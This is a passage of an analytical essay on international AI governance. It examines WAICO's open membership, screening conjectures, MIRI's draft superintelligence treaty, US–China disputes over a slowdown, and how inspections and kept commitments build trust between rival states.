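WAICO scores +2, GPAI −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. All four bodies with a values test score −1 or lower, and the four open ones all score zero or higher. The main finding is that only WAICO and the 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an orientation towards sovereignty and development. Since the initiative is a declaration, WAICO would be the first organisation to combine the two.

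That finding is more fragile than it looks. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, and zero is not a neutral score. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all and stresses development as heavily as WAICO does, scores +1, and the team places it near the centre. China's 2023 initiative scores +1.5 because of a half-point difference on one principle, and the team counts it as being in the new position.

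The team acknowledges that it has not tested whether a second group of coders would give the same scores. It also says that it based its reading of WAICO on a founding statement and its reading of several others on negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. It adds that its fifteen cases are a small selection from more than a hundred institutions. On a separate five-point scale for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership, WAICO scored 1 and GPAI 4.

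### Three predictions about who would join

The first of the team's three predictions, that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, has held up well. None of the 37 states on the July lists belongs to the OECD, and 28 of them were among the 118 that had taken part in none of the seven initiatives in the UN count. The other nine had taken part through the G20 (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa), GPAI (Senegal and Serbia), Bletchley (Kenya) or the Council of Europe (Georgia). WAICO therefore includes about a quarter of the 118, while about 90 still take part in none of the eight initiatives.

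The second prediction, that WAICO would set no values-based or political condition for membership, appears to be right. The members include Brazil, an electoral democracy; Laos, a one-party state; Oman, a monarchy; and Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021. The purposes of the UN Charter include encouraging respect for human rights, but every UN member has already accepted the Charter, so a reference to it excludes none of them. Only the treaty's rules on admission could settle whether the prediction is right.

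The third prediction was that few GPAI members would sign. Three of GPAI's 46 member countries signed in July: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. If the 37 signatories had been drawn at random from the UN's members, about nine would be in GPAI.

But the gap comes entirely from the OECD countries, which all belong to GPAI and have all stayed out of WAICO. Three of the eight GPAI countries outside the OECD joined WAICO (38%), compared with 34 of the 147 UN members outside GPAI (23%). These numbers are small, but there is no sign that endorsing GPAI's values makes a state less likely to join WAICO. Staying out seems more closely related to wealth and alliance with Washington.

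None of the predictions was very risky. When the team made them, reports were already circulating about which regions China had invited members from, and the team says it based its predictions on those reports. The third also follows largely from the first, because a body without rich countries cannot share many members with one made up mainly of rich countries.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

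The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closer to universal membership than WAICO does. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025, together with a scientific panel, and the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. UN members can take part without signing an agreement or joining a founding group.

The panel, by contrast, has only 40 seats, filled by experts serving as individuals. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, despite strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). This arrangement is sensible because every state has a vote on who sits on the panel, but the panel is small enough to write a report.

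The vote also showed the weakness of universal bodies. A majority can set up a panel over American objections, but it can't make American companies show the panel their unreleased models. Most of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025 were American, so a panel without American cooperation would have to study the most advanced systems from outside. WAICO has a worse version of this problem, because China is its only known member that built a model in that count.

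### What an open door reveals

By the logic of screening, founders learn nothing about a new member's intentions if states can join without giving anything up. Iran and Dominica signed the same agreement within a day of each other, and their signatures are equally poor evidence of how either would behave under a limit on dangerous AI.

Supporters of open membership can argue, as they can for GPAI, that members have little to cheat on. This is true of technical standards, and a hostile member would gain almost nothing from WAICO's open-source work that it could not already download. I find this convincing for the tasks WAICO has taken on so far. It also means that WAICO, like the dialogue between the United States and China, is a weak counterexample to Conjecture M2.

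Open membership has not made WAICO universal, though. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so dozens of governments probably sent officials but did not sign. WAICO has 38 members, fewer than GPAI, even though GPAI has a values test and a veto.

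Governments other than the founders can also make membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) less attractive. A state considering joining has to weigh its relations with Washington, which has drafted a letter telling its own partners not to join rival initiatives. The more a state depends on the United States, the more it risks by joining, whatever it intends to do with AI. The benefits also vary. China says that WAICO will concentrate on practical help for poorer countries, so Lesotho may expect a good deal from membership, while Norway can expect little.

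China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has described WAICO as something China set up with "like-minded" countries (志同道合), as 吳 (2026) reported in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Western governments use the same phrase for their own clubs. But WAICO's members are not a Chinese bloc. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei all signed, although their claims in the South China Sea conflict with China's. India, the largest developing country and a rival of China, is missing from the July lists. WAICO's members seem to share an interest in cheap access to AI more than a common foreign policy.

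Almost every applicant meets the condition of being a "sovereign state", but Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, does not. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be very unlikely to admit it to an organisation based in Shanghai. Taiwan has no seat at the UN either. Its absence would be a serious gap in an agreement that relied on tracking chips.

An open organisation would face a harder problem if it later took on work where members could gain by cheating, such as limiting training runs. Its members would have joined without accepting inspections, and an organisation with respect for sovereignty as a founding principle would be poorly placed to insist on them. The obvious remedy is an optional protocol that binds only the states that sign it, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained wider inspection powers in the 1990s. Such a protocol would need its own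 entry terms, and states would then have to decide whom to trust, which open membership had let them postpone.

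## The case for including the rivals whose AI matters most

An organisation open to every state can put off deciding whom to trust. Another school of thought accepts that some states are distrusted but reaches the opposite conclusion from Conjecture M2. It holds that if the state others trust least also builds some of the most capable models, that state's membership matters most. The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War rivals when they agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the cap was useful because both could exceed it.

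Including a rival can make sense even if other states distrust it, but only if inspection can partly substitute for trust and the rival would do more harm outside the agreement than inside it.

### What the 2001 project found

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, who proposed M1 and M2, also gathered the first evidence on them. *Rational Design* (2001), their closing article in the same special issue, compared the conjectures with eight studies on subjects from NATO to aviation and prisoners of war. Both studies that tested M2 supported it. M1 failed all three of its tests, though two of those results were qualified.

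Two successes are weak evidence for M2, especially as one of them was Kydd's study of NATO. Contributors also picked the conjectures most directly relevant to their own cases, which could make the results look stronger than they are. However, the editors wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, which counts in the conjectures' favour.

M1's failure carries more weight because the people who reported it had expected states to use membership to shut out cheats. On reflection, they noted that international institutions rarely expel members, so cheats have little reason to fear losing their place. James Morrow's study of prisoner-of-war treaties was one of those that contradicted M1. The enemy's signature on such a treaty matters most to a soldier, and Morrow found that wide membership helped because joining signalled that a state accepted a common set of rules.

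Koremenos and colleagues also concluded that scholars often say "enforcement problem" when they mean uncertainty about behaviour or intentions. The 2001 results offer some support for an entry test if doubts about China's intentions are the main obstacle to an AI agreement, but none for keeping China out if the obstacle is that any state in its position would be tempted to cheat.

### Polluters and their victims

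Mitchell and Keilbach (2001) give the clearest explanation of M1's failure in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*. They studied agreements about harm that crosses borders, using the cases of whaling, the ozone layer and pollution of the Rhine.

Some harms are symmetric, meaning that every state both causes them and suffers from them. Each whaling nation depleted the stock that all of them hunted, so each had a reason to catch less if the others did too. States facing such harms tend to write narrow agreements based on reciprocity.

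Salt from French potash mines in Alsace flowed down the Rhine to Dutch growers and waterworks, while France suffered little from it. A treaty among only the downstream states would have left the mines running, and France had nothing to gain from a bargain about water alone, so the others had to offer it something else. Under a convention of 1976, the Netherlands, West Germany and Switzerland agreed to cover most of the cost of keeping the salt out of the river. Rich countries did something similar for the ozone layer in 1990, when they set up a fund to help poorer ones replace the chemicals that damaged it. China and India joined the ozone treaty soon afterwards.

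Victims with enough power can threaten polluters instead of paying them. The United States, which had given up commercial whaling, pressured whaling nations by threatening to restrict their access to American fishing grounds. But polluters can see that an agreement built on sanctions will be aimed at them, so they try to block it or stay out. Payment has drawbacks too, because every victim would rather that another victim paid, and the money may go to states that would have stopped anyway. Mitchell and Keilbach add that such an exchange needs precise, binding terms, because each side benefits only if the other delivers exactly what it promised.

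Several AI risks resemble pollution of the Rhine, because the harm can cross borders. If a company in California or Hangzhou releases a model that helps criminals write malware or design a pathogen, the damage may fall on Kenya or Brazil, which had no part in building it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that a state can't fully protect itself by regulating at home, since its people can use foreign models and foreign accidents can reach them. An agreement on these risks that left out the developers' governments would include countries that could be harmed but not the ones where the models are built.

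Loss of control over a superintelligent system would endanger the people of the United States and China equally. If both governments believed in the danger, they could exchange commitments without either paying the other. If only one believed in it, the other would see itself as an upstream state on a shared river, asked to give something up for its neighbour's peace of mind, and would probably want compensation.

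A race for military advantage fits neither pattern. A polluter does not want the Dutch to lose their crops, but a state seeking dominance wants its rival to be weaker, so a reward would have to match the value of dominance. Other AI problems, such as biased hiring software or a government's surveillance of its own citizens, stay mostly within borders. Like-minded states can write rules on these problems without China and lose little.

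Offering a state benefits to join is the opposite of imposing a burden on entry, as in M2. In the earlier screening example, access to members' models attracted the exploitative state, which defeated the founders' purpose. If the founders instead want that state's data centres inspected, attracting it into the agreement is a success.

Members would still need to give rivals a reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests offering access to advanced AI or computing resources, or banning AI imports from countries that fail to meet the agreed standards, much as states refuse flights from places without international aviation certification. China builds strong models of its own, so access to foreign ones is a weak inducement, and an import ban would do little against models that anyone can download. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger inducement, because Chinese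 developers still depend heavily on foreign ones.

### What leaving China out would cost

If American developers paused and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese would eventually catch up, so the pause could delay a dangerous capability only by the length of the American lead. Suppose that American developers are 12 months away from such a capability and Chinese developers are 6 months behind them. Without a pause, American companies reach it in 12 months. If they stop, Chinese companies reach it in 18. The delay is 6 months, and it would be the same if the capability were 3 or 30 months away.

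Slowing down instead of stopping would delay the frontier by the same amount. If American companies worked at half speed, Chinese companies would draw level after 12 months. The Americans would have made 6 months' worth of progress by then, so the frontier would again be 6 months behind where it would have been.

The delay therefore equals the gap between the two countries, which is six or seven months on the estimates given earlier. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, estimated it at about six months. They also guessed that if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

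| Who holds back | Who catches up first | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 6–7 months |
| United States and its allies | China | 6–7 months |
| United States and China | A developer in a third country | A couple of years |
| Every state | A secret project or a state that withdraws | No fixed limit |

Adding Britain, Japan and France to an American pause would not extend it unless they also slowed China. Adding China would extend it by about a year and a half. Third countries would matter once China joined, because one of them would then be the closest competitor outside the pause.

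The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present pace even with no American developers to follow. If ChinaTalk is right that they benefit a lot from following close behind, a pause could gain more than six months. Allies could gain more time by withholding chips and chipmaking machines from China. If that cut China's speed by a third, the 18 months in the example would become 27, and the pause would gain 15 months instead of 6. So an allied club that excluded China could gain more from slowing it than from its own members' restraint. But a single theft of an American model could close the gap overnight.

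The value of half a year depends on what developers need the time for. Six months might be enough to finish testing one model or fix a known security flaw. MIRI's researchers think making superintelligence safe could take decades, and even a five-year halt might be too short.

Exclusion may also reduce trust, though the evidence is more mixed than section two's account of Russia suggests. In Kydd's model, as Koremenos and colleagues summarise it, stricter entry criteria make an alliance less alarming to the state outside it. If the criteria are strict enough, enlargement can even reassure that state, because an alliance with aggressive plans would have admitted more members. By this reasoning, Beijing should worry less about a club of seven with demanding rules than about one that quickly admits 25 states and asks little of them.

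### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers wrote a full legal text based on the argument for inclusion, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for a leading model of the time, and would restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

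Under the proposal, the United States and China must both join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that appoints the agreement's chief administrator, approves surprise inspections and sets the budget, which Council members pay. Council decisions would need consensus, so each of the two countries would have a veto. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would go ahead only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Other states could join freely, and the Council could add some of them to its members, but ordinary parties could only recommend amendments. The suggested model for Taiwan is its arrangement for nuclear material, under which it accepts inspections and regards itself as bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

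Much of the pressure on other states would come from chips. Only parties could run large AI clusters or own advanced chip factories. They could generally buy chips from one another, but sellers would normally have to refuse buyers in non-party states. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's approval even between parties, because a state might join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

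Non-parties that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, seizure of their chips or airstrikes on their data centres. The draft forbids using such action to take territory or change a government. A state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving, and parties have a right to act against it after it has left. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the draft has such strict terms and why they might not be enough.

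This design has no test of values or alignment. A state that joined under the threat of losing its chips would reveal almost nothing about its intentions, and the researchers don't rely on membership for that. They assume distrust and try to make verification good enough for states to cooperate despite it. In Mitchell and Keilbach's terms, the United States and China would bargain by reciprocity, then use both rewards and threats on everyone else.

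The weakest point is the treatment of the two leaders, the United States and China. Inspectors would check smaller states, but these two would mostly have to check each other. Surprise inspections and findings that a party broke the rules both require consensus on the Council, so on a plain reading either country could block them when it was the suspect. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and on the right of any party to take protective action without waiting for the Council.

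The researchers concede that neither government has the political will for this and that the United States would be giving up its lead. They sketch one possible route in stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines between the two powers, which might also teach each side something about the other. Annual confidential reports on data centres would come next, before any limits. The researchers offer this sequence as an illustration, not a recommendation.

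### Britain's invitation to China

Britain faced this choice on a small scale when it planned the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would attend, then moved towards inviting China, reportedly over objections from the EU, the United States and Japan. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, set out the arguments shortly before the event. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the House of Commons defence committee, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start". Participants at a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, said China was more likely to respect a framework it had helped to write, and that the summit might be the only chance to involve it.

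Air Street Press opposed the invitation. It argued that China regulates AI mainly to protect the Communist Party's control of information and that Beijing had a record of subverting the bodies it joins. It also argued that it made little sense to bring in an adversary that already knew what it wanted to govern when democracies had not yet agreed on this among themselves.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied to such criticism that no serious strategy for AI could leave out the leading AI powers. China's vice-minister of science and technology attended the first day of the summit, and China joined 27 other countries and the EU in declaring that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of like-minded governments and company heads. They agreed, without China, that governments would help to test new models before release.

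The result at Bletchley doesn't settle the argument. China did not hijack the declaration, but the text was not binding, so it had little to gain by doing so. Taking part in 2023 also did not commit China to later agreements, and it stayed out of the Seoul statement six months later. The warning that Bletchley might be the only opportunity to involve China was wrong. China signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, which Britain and the United States refused to sign, and opened a dialogue with Washington in 2026.

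The split format let Britain hear from China without showing China how Western governments test models. That works for an exchange of views, but a limit on training would have to bind China too, so China would need to be in the same session as everyone else.

### The rival as a member

Critics of inclusion reasonably reply that a rival inside an agreement can stall it, weaken its terms or exploit it, and that an agreement its members wrongly trust may be worse than none.

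Air Street Press says that Chinese officials at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for communications standards, made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted, and told them to obstruct study groups until the others accepted Chinese proposals. It also says that China still breaks market-opening commitments it made to join the World Trade Organization in 2001. This is an opinion piece that selects its cases, and it acknowledges that democracies defeated many of the efforts it describes. If China accepted the WTO's demanding entry terms and then ignored them, those terms did not screen it out, which also weakens the case for using such terms to restrict membership.

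Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member could weaken the limits on AI training by blocking updates to them. The researchers estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that rate despite the ban and China vetoed every change to the limits for two years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice what went into DeepSeek's R1 model. The chief administrator could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both China and the United States approved it. The United States could use its veto in the same way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also works by consensus and admitted China in 2004, runs a similar risk.

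If China joined the agreement but trained in secret while American companies complied, it would reach the frontier in about six months, as it would from outside, or later if secrecy slowed it down. Judged by delay alone, a cheating member is therefore no worse than an excluded rival. But cheating would be harder to notice. Washington would know that an excluded rival was racing and could resume training before being overtaken.

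Inspectors and intelligence agencies would thus have to uncover a serious violation within about half a year. That looks possible for the largest projects. The MIRI researchers estimate that 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run at the legal limit in a little over a day, and a run a hundred times larger in about four months. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre of that size, but they may not find one with 1,000 chips, which would reach the limit in 12 days and need more than three years for the larger run. An agreement would be much riskier if small runs became dangerous, so the draft restricts research as well as chips.

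Negotiators could reduce the danger of stalling by giving the rival a seat without a veto. But neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept limits on its own AI companies on those terms, so including them probably requires giving them a veto.

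## Is the uncertainty about states' intentions or about AI itself?

Whether founders should keep a rival out or bring it in depends partly on whether they are unsure about its intentions or about AI itself. An entry test can help only with uncertainty about intentions, so founders should work out which kind they face before they debate whether to base membership on values, alliances or capability.

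If an agreement's founders think a government wants to exploit them when it really doubts that AI is dangerous, they will shut out a state that better evidence might have persuaded. If they make the opposite mistake, they will send studies of the danger to a government that already believes in it and intends to win the AI race anyway.

### What evidence would settle it

One way to tell the kinds of uncertainty apart is to ask which kind of perfect evidence would end the disagreement. If Washington could decide whether to sign after reading the Chinese leadership's secret plans, its doubt is about intentions. If a conclusive risk evaluation of next year's models would lead the two sides to agree, the doubt is about the state of the world. If they would need an inspector's report on a data centre, the doubt is about behaviour.

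Koremenos and colleagues describe a trade dispute that involved all three kinds of uncertainty. European governments restricted imports of American beef from cattle treated with hormones, and American officials could not be sure whether the aim was to protect consumers' health or farmers' profits. There was also scientific doubt about the hormones until a World Trade Organization panel ruled that they posed no health threat. Labels would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but someone would have had to check that the labels were accurate.

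The ruling on the science probably also made European motives easier to judge. Before it, a government might have restricted the beef for either reason. Afterwards, a government that kept its restriction seemed more likely to be protecting its farmers, though it might simply have distrusted the panel. Something similar could happen with AI. While the danger is in dispute, a government's refusal to accept limits is weak evidence of its intentions, so agreement on the science could make a later entry test more informative.

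When states are unsure about one another's behaviour, Koremenos and colleagues expect a central body to collect reports on what members do. The International Coffee Organization, for example, adds up importing countries' reports of what exporters have shipped. An AI agreement could similarly require chip sellers to report their sales, so that inspectors could check a buyer's declaration of its AI compute against those reports. Neither this design nor shared science needs restrictive membership, and a register of chip sales would have fewer gaps if more states joined.

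### A government that refuses to slow down

Suppose that a slowdown would remove the danger of an AI catastrophe but cost a government its chance of winning the race. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that the government expects without a slowdown, L its loss from a catastrophe, and W its gain from winning. It refuses to slow down when

W > pL.

Suppose L is 1,000. A doubtful government that puts p at 1% and values winning at 20 refuses to slow down, because 20 is more than 10. An ambitious government that puts p at 10% and values winning at 200 also refuses, because 200 is more than 100. If both then raised their estimate of p to 15% after a risk evaluation, the doubtful government would agree to slow down, but the ambitious one would still refuse. Before the evaluation, an entry rule that required a slowdown would have excluded both, so their responses to it would not have revealed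 the difference between them.

A government can give both doubt about AI's danger and a wish to win as reasons for resisting a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Over the next few days, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, President Trump called the danger "a hoax" and said that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". If he sincerely doubts the danger, evidence of it might change his policy. If the wish to win matters more, the evidence would have to be strong enough to outweigh a very large prize. His statements are a poor guide to which reason matters more, because a president who wants to win has a reason to play down the danger.

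In his essay, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Observers can check that forecast, but much of the evidence for such claims is inside the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied to Amodei and to OpenAI's Sam Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models scared it, but he suspected that the companies also wanted to limit their legal liability.

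Sacks was therefore unsure about the state of the world and about the companies' motives, and a rule on which states may join would help with neither. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in AI laboratories would help more, because they could report on models that officials haven't seen. If several governments chose the evaluators together, a doubtful government would have less reason to dismiss the results as a rival's trick or a company's sales pitch.

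### Racing to general AI or spreading it through the economy

The dispute over what China's leaders want from AI is much closer to pure uncertainty about intentions. Some observers think the leaders are racing to build general AI, which would match people at most mental tasks. Others think they mainly want to spread ordinary AI through factories, hospitals and offices.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report evidence for both views in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its use across the country. But it also pushed AI development "with unmistakable urgency" and sought self-sufficiency in everything from chips to models. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek's chief executive had met Premier Li Qiang and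 President Xi Jinping.

The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, describes AI as Beijing's tool for growth and for strengthening China's global power. According to a Greek summary, enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, an analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that China's government considers AI a core sovereign capability and does not want to risk its progress in closing the gap with American models. This is evidence that China is racing to catch up, which a government might do without aiming at general AI.

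China's safety work does not settle the matter either. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backs it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. As of mid-2025 the association did not test models itself. In September 2026 Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and the hypothetical case of a system that improves itself. Leaders who cared only about factory software would have had less reason to include that case, but the framework lists it as a risk, not as something China plans to build.

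China's shortage of chips makes its intentions harder to read. It has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, so leaders who wanted to race might still emphasise ordinary applications because they did not yet have enough chips for the largest training runs. If, for example, leaders who wanted to race would emphasise ordinary applications 60% of the time and leaders who did not would do so 95% of the time, seeing that emphasis would lower an observer's probability that China's leaders want to race only from 50% to 39%.

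Secret plans would be the best evidence of a government's intentions, but its response to a well-chosen condition of membership might also reveal something. A cap on the largest training runs, with no limit on everyday uses, would be a small sacrifice for a government that mainly wanted to spread AI through its economy and a large one for a government that wanted to race. This is a good case for Conjecture M2, provided that inspectors could enforce the cap. But if the cap came with tighter controls on chips for ordinary use, even a government that didn't want to race might refuse.

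### Why Washington and Beijing resisted a slowdown

Both governments resisted Amodei's proposal, but they gave different reasons. US House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", a worry about what Chinese developers would do during an American pause. Trump argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) replied that crowning a winner would not make shared risks disappear.

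Beijing's first official response came two days after Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he was more conciliatory, saying that China took AI's risks seriously and wanted stronger safeguards to stop it getting out of control, but that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

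So Beijing was objecting to American motives, not disputing the danger. Amodei wanted democracies to keep as much of their lead as possible and the United States to keep restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China. A Global Times editorial, quoted by Mint, called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Omdia analyst said that Beijing saw the calls as an effort to lock in the American advantage and would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, told the Guardian that Amodei and China's government had more in common than people might assume.

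| Stated reason for resisting | What is in doubt | Evidence that could answer it | Design it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is a hoax (Trump) | The state of the world | Evaluations of unreleased models | Shared science |
| China would overtake a country that paused (Johnson) | China's behaviour during a pause | Inspections of Chinese data centres | Monitoring |
| A slowdown would lock in the American lead (Beijing, according to the Omdia analyst) | American intentions | An offer that costs the United States part of its lead | An entry price that the United States pays |
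| Whoever wins AI, wins (Trump) | Nothing | None | Compensation, if any is large enough |

In the usual account of M2, founders screen the states that want to join, but on this reading of Beijing's objection, China would be screening the United States. Washington could, for example, offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for a joint cap on training. That would be a bigger sacrifice for an American government that wanted dominance than for one that mainly wanted safety. The offer would also test Beijing's sincerity, because if China still refused, its complaint about the terms would look more like a pretext.

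Trump and Xi still disagreed about regulation when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told other leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

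### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

Either government would find it hard to prove it was keeping that promise. A program that recommends targets to an officer might need only a small change to attack on its own. Inspectors would therefore have to see the military's software and how officers use it, which most armed forces would refuse to allow.

Limits on civilian AI raise the same problem because AI is dual-use, meaning that the same chips and models can serve civilian and military ends. A data centre might train a customer-service model one month and a model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks the next. Inspectors can count the chips, but to learn what they are used for, they would have to examine the code, the data or the finished model. One member of China's safety association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, supports civilian industry bodies and also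 does testing for the military industry, according to Singer and colleagues. A foreign evaluator would struggle to examine either kind of work without asking about the other.

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, between proving compliance and keeping secrets, is harsher for data centres than for missile silos. Suppose that a state gains 6 by cheating on an agreement and loses 20 if it is caught, so inspectors must catch at least 30% of cheats to deter it. An honest state gains 5 from the agreement, minus the value of any secrets that inspection exposes. Inspectors who count missile silos might catch 40% of cheats and expose secrets worth 1, so an honest state would still gain 4. Inspectors who count data centres might catch only 10%, too few to deter cheating. If they also read the training records, they might catch 40% but expose secrets worth 8, leaving an honest state 3 worse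 off than with no agreement. In this example, neither level of inspection makes an agreement on data centres possible, even if both governments are honest and want one.

Dual use can therefore turn uncertainty about behaviour into uncertainty about intentions, because a rival may take an honest state's refusal as proof of bad faith. Stricter entry terms would only produce more such refusals. A better remedy is an inspection method that exposes less. If a device could show only whether a training run had stayed below the legal limit, catching 40% of cheats and exposing secrets worth 2, an honest state would gain a net 3 by joining, so it would join.

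### The view that rivals' aims are well known

Some people would reject M2 for AI because they think there is little doubt about what the rivals want. Washington says that it wants to stay ahead, and Beijing wants to close the gap. Realists, who think fear of destruction and concern for sovereignty dominate international politics, would expect states to want these things whoever governed them. But nobody knows how capable AI will become or how close each side is to the most powerful systems. This would be nearly the reverse of the late Cold War, when states' intentions were more uncertain than their capabilities.

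The wide range of estimates for China's compute and for its lag behind American models supports this view. If capability is the main unknown, founders should focus on shared science and monitoring, and admit any state that accepts both. Better science would not always help, though. An evaluation showing a serious danger to everyone might bring the rivals together, but one showing that the leader could soon gain a decisive military advantage might make them race harder.

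The weakness of this view is that broad aims don't determine how a government would act under an agreement. A government that wants to win might accept a verified cap if it thought the danger was 10%, or might refuse one even at 30%. Its rivals may know that it wants to win but not what it would give up for safety, and requiring a sacrifice for entry is a way to find out.

A government may itself be unsure of its intentions. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states know their own preferences. That is reasonable for tariffs or fishing rights, but less so for a technology whose effects are still in dispute. In September, Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax. In November, he told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements. If his government had not yet decided in September what it would accept in November,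 an entry test could not have revealed it.

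## Are rivals' intentions learned better inside an agreement or outside it?

An entry test lets founders assess a state only once, when it applies. Leaders and their intentions change, so members might learn more by watching what a state does after it joins. But members who rely on conduct have to admit the state first, and may discover its intentions only when it cheats them. A state that meets a demanding entry requirement reveals something about its intentions before members have shared any secrets with it.

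Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, in *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, point out that applicants can misrepresent themselves and that members can judge sincerity more easily in hindsight. Members presented Saudi Arabia with 70,000 pages of criteria when it applied to the World Trade Organization, but paperwork cannot show how a government will behave ten years later. One of their examples is Mercosur, a South American trade bloc founded in 1991 with a programme of open markets. After financial crises at home, Brazil and Argentina found Venezuela's oil attractive, and some thought they could influence its socialist president, Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister called letting him in "a tremendous error". Venezuela became a full member in 2012, and in December 2016 the other members suspended it for failing to adopt rules it had accepted on joining.

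### What a kept promise reveals

Suppose that members ask a new state to honour a small commitment, such as filing an accurate list of its data centres every year. If 90% of cooperative states and 60% of exploitative ones would do so, and members start with a trust of 0.5, one honoured commitment raises their trust to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

Each honoured commitment multiplies the odds that the state is cooperative by 1.5. Three independent ones multiply the odds by 3.375, which raises trust to about 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 reached by passing the earlier hypothetical entry test. A few years of modest good behaviour can therefore raise trust as much as a demanding entry test, if members can wait that long.

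A broken commitment changes trust much more than a kept one. Only 10% of cooperative states would break a commitment, compared with 40% of exploitative states, so one breach lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.2. After three kept commitments and one broken one, trust would be about 0.46, still lower than at the start. Members therefore need some way to allow for honest mistakes, or they will treat cooperative states as exploitative because of errors as minor as a late form.

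These figures assume that members can see every violation. If they detect only half, 95% of cooperative states and 80% of exploitative ones will appear to comply. One apparently honoured commitment then raises trust only to 0.54, and three raise it to 0.63. Members of an agreement without inspectors would learn little more about a state than outsiders do.

The three commitments must also be independent. If a government decides once whether to be honest and then follows that policy every year, its second and third reports add nothing to the first, and trust stays at 0.6. Monthly reports would therefore not necessarily provide more evidence than annual ones. Where one violation could be disastrous, as in the earlier example that required a trust of about 0.94, members would need seven independent kept promises in a row. At one a year, that would take seven years, which is a long time in AI.

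### The exploiter that waits

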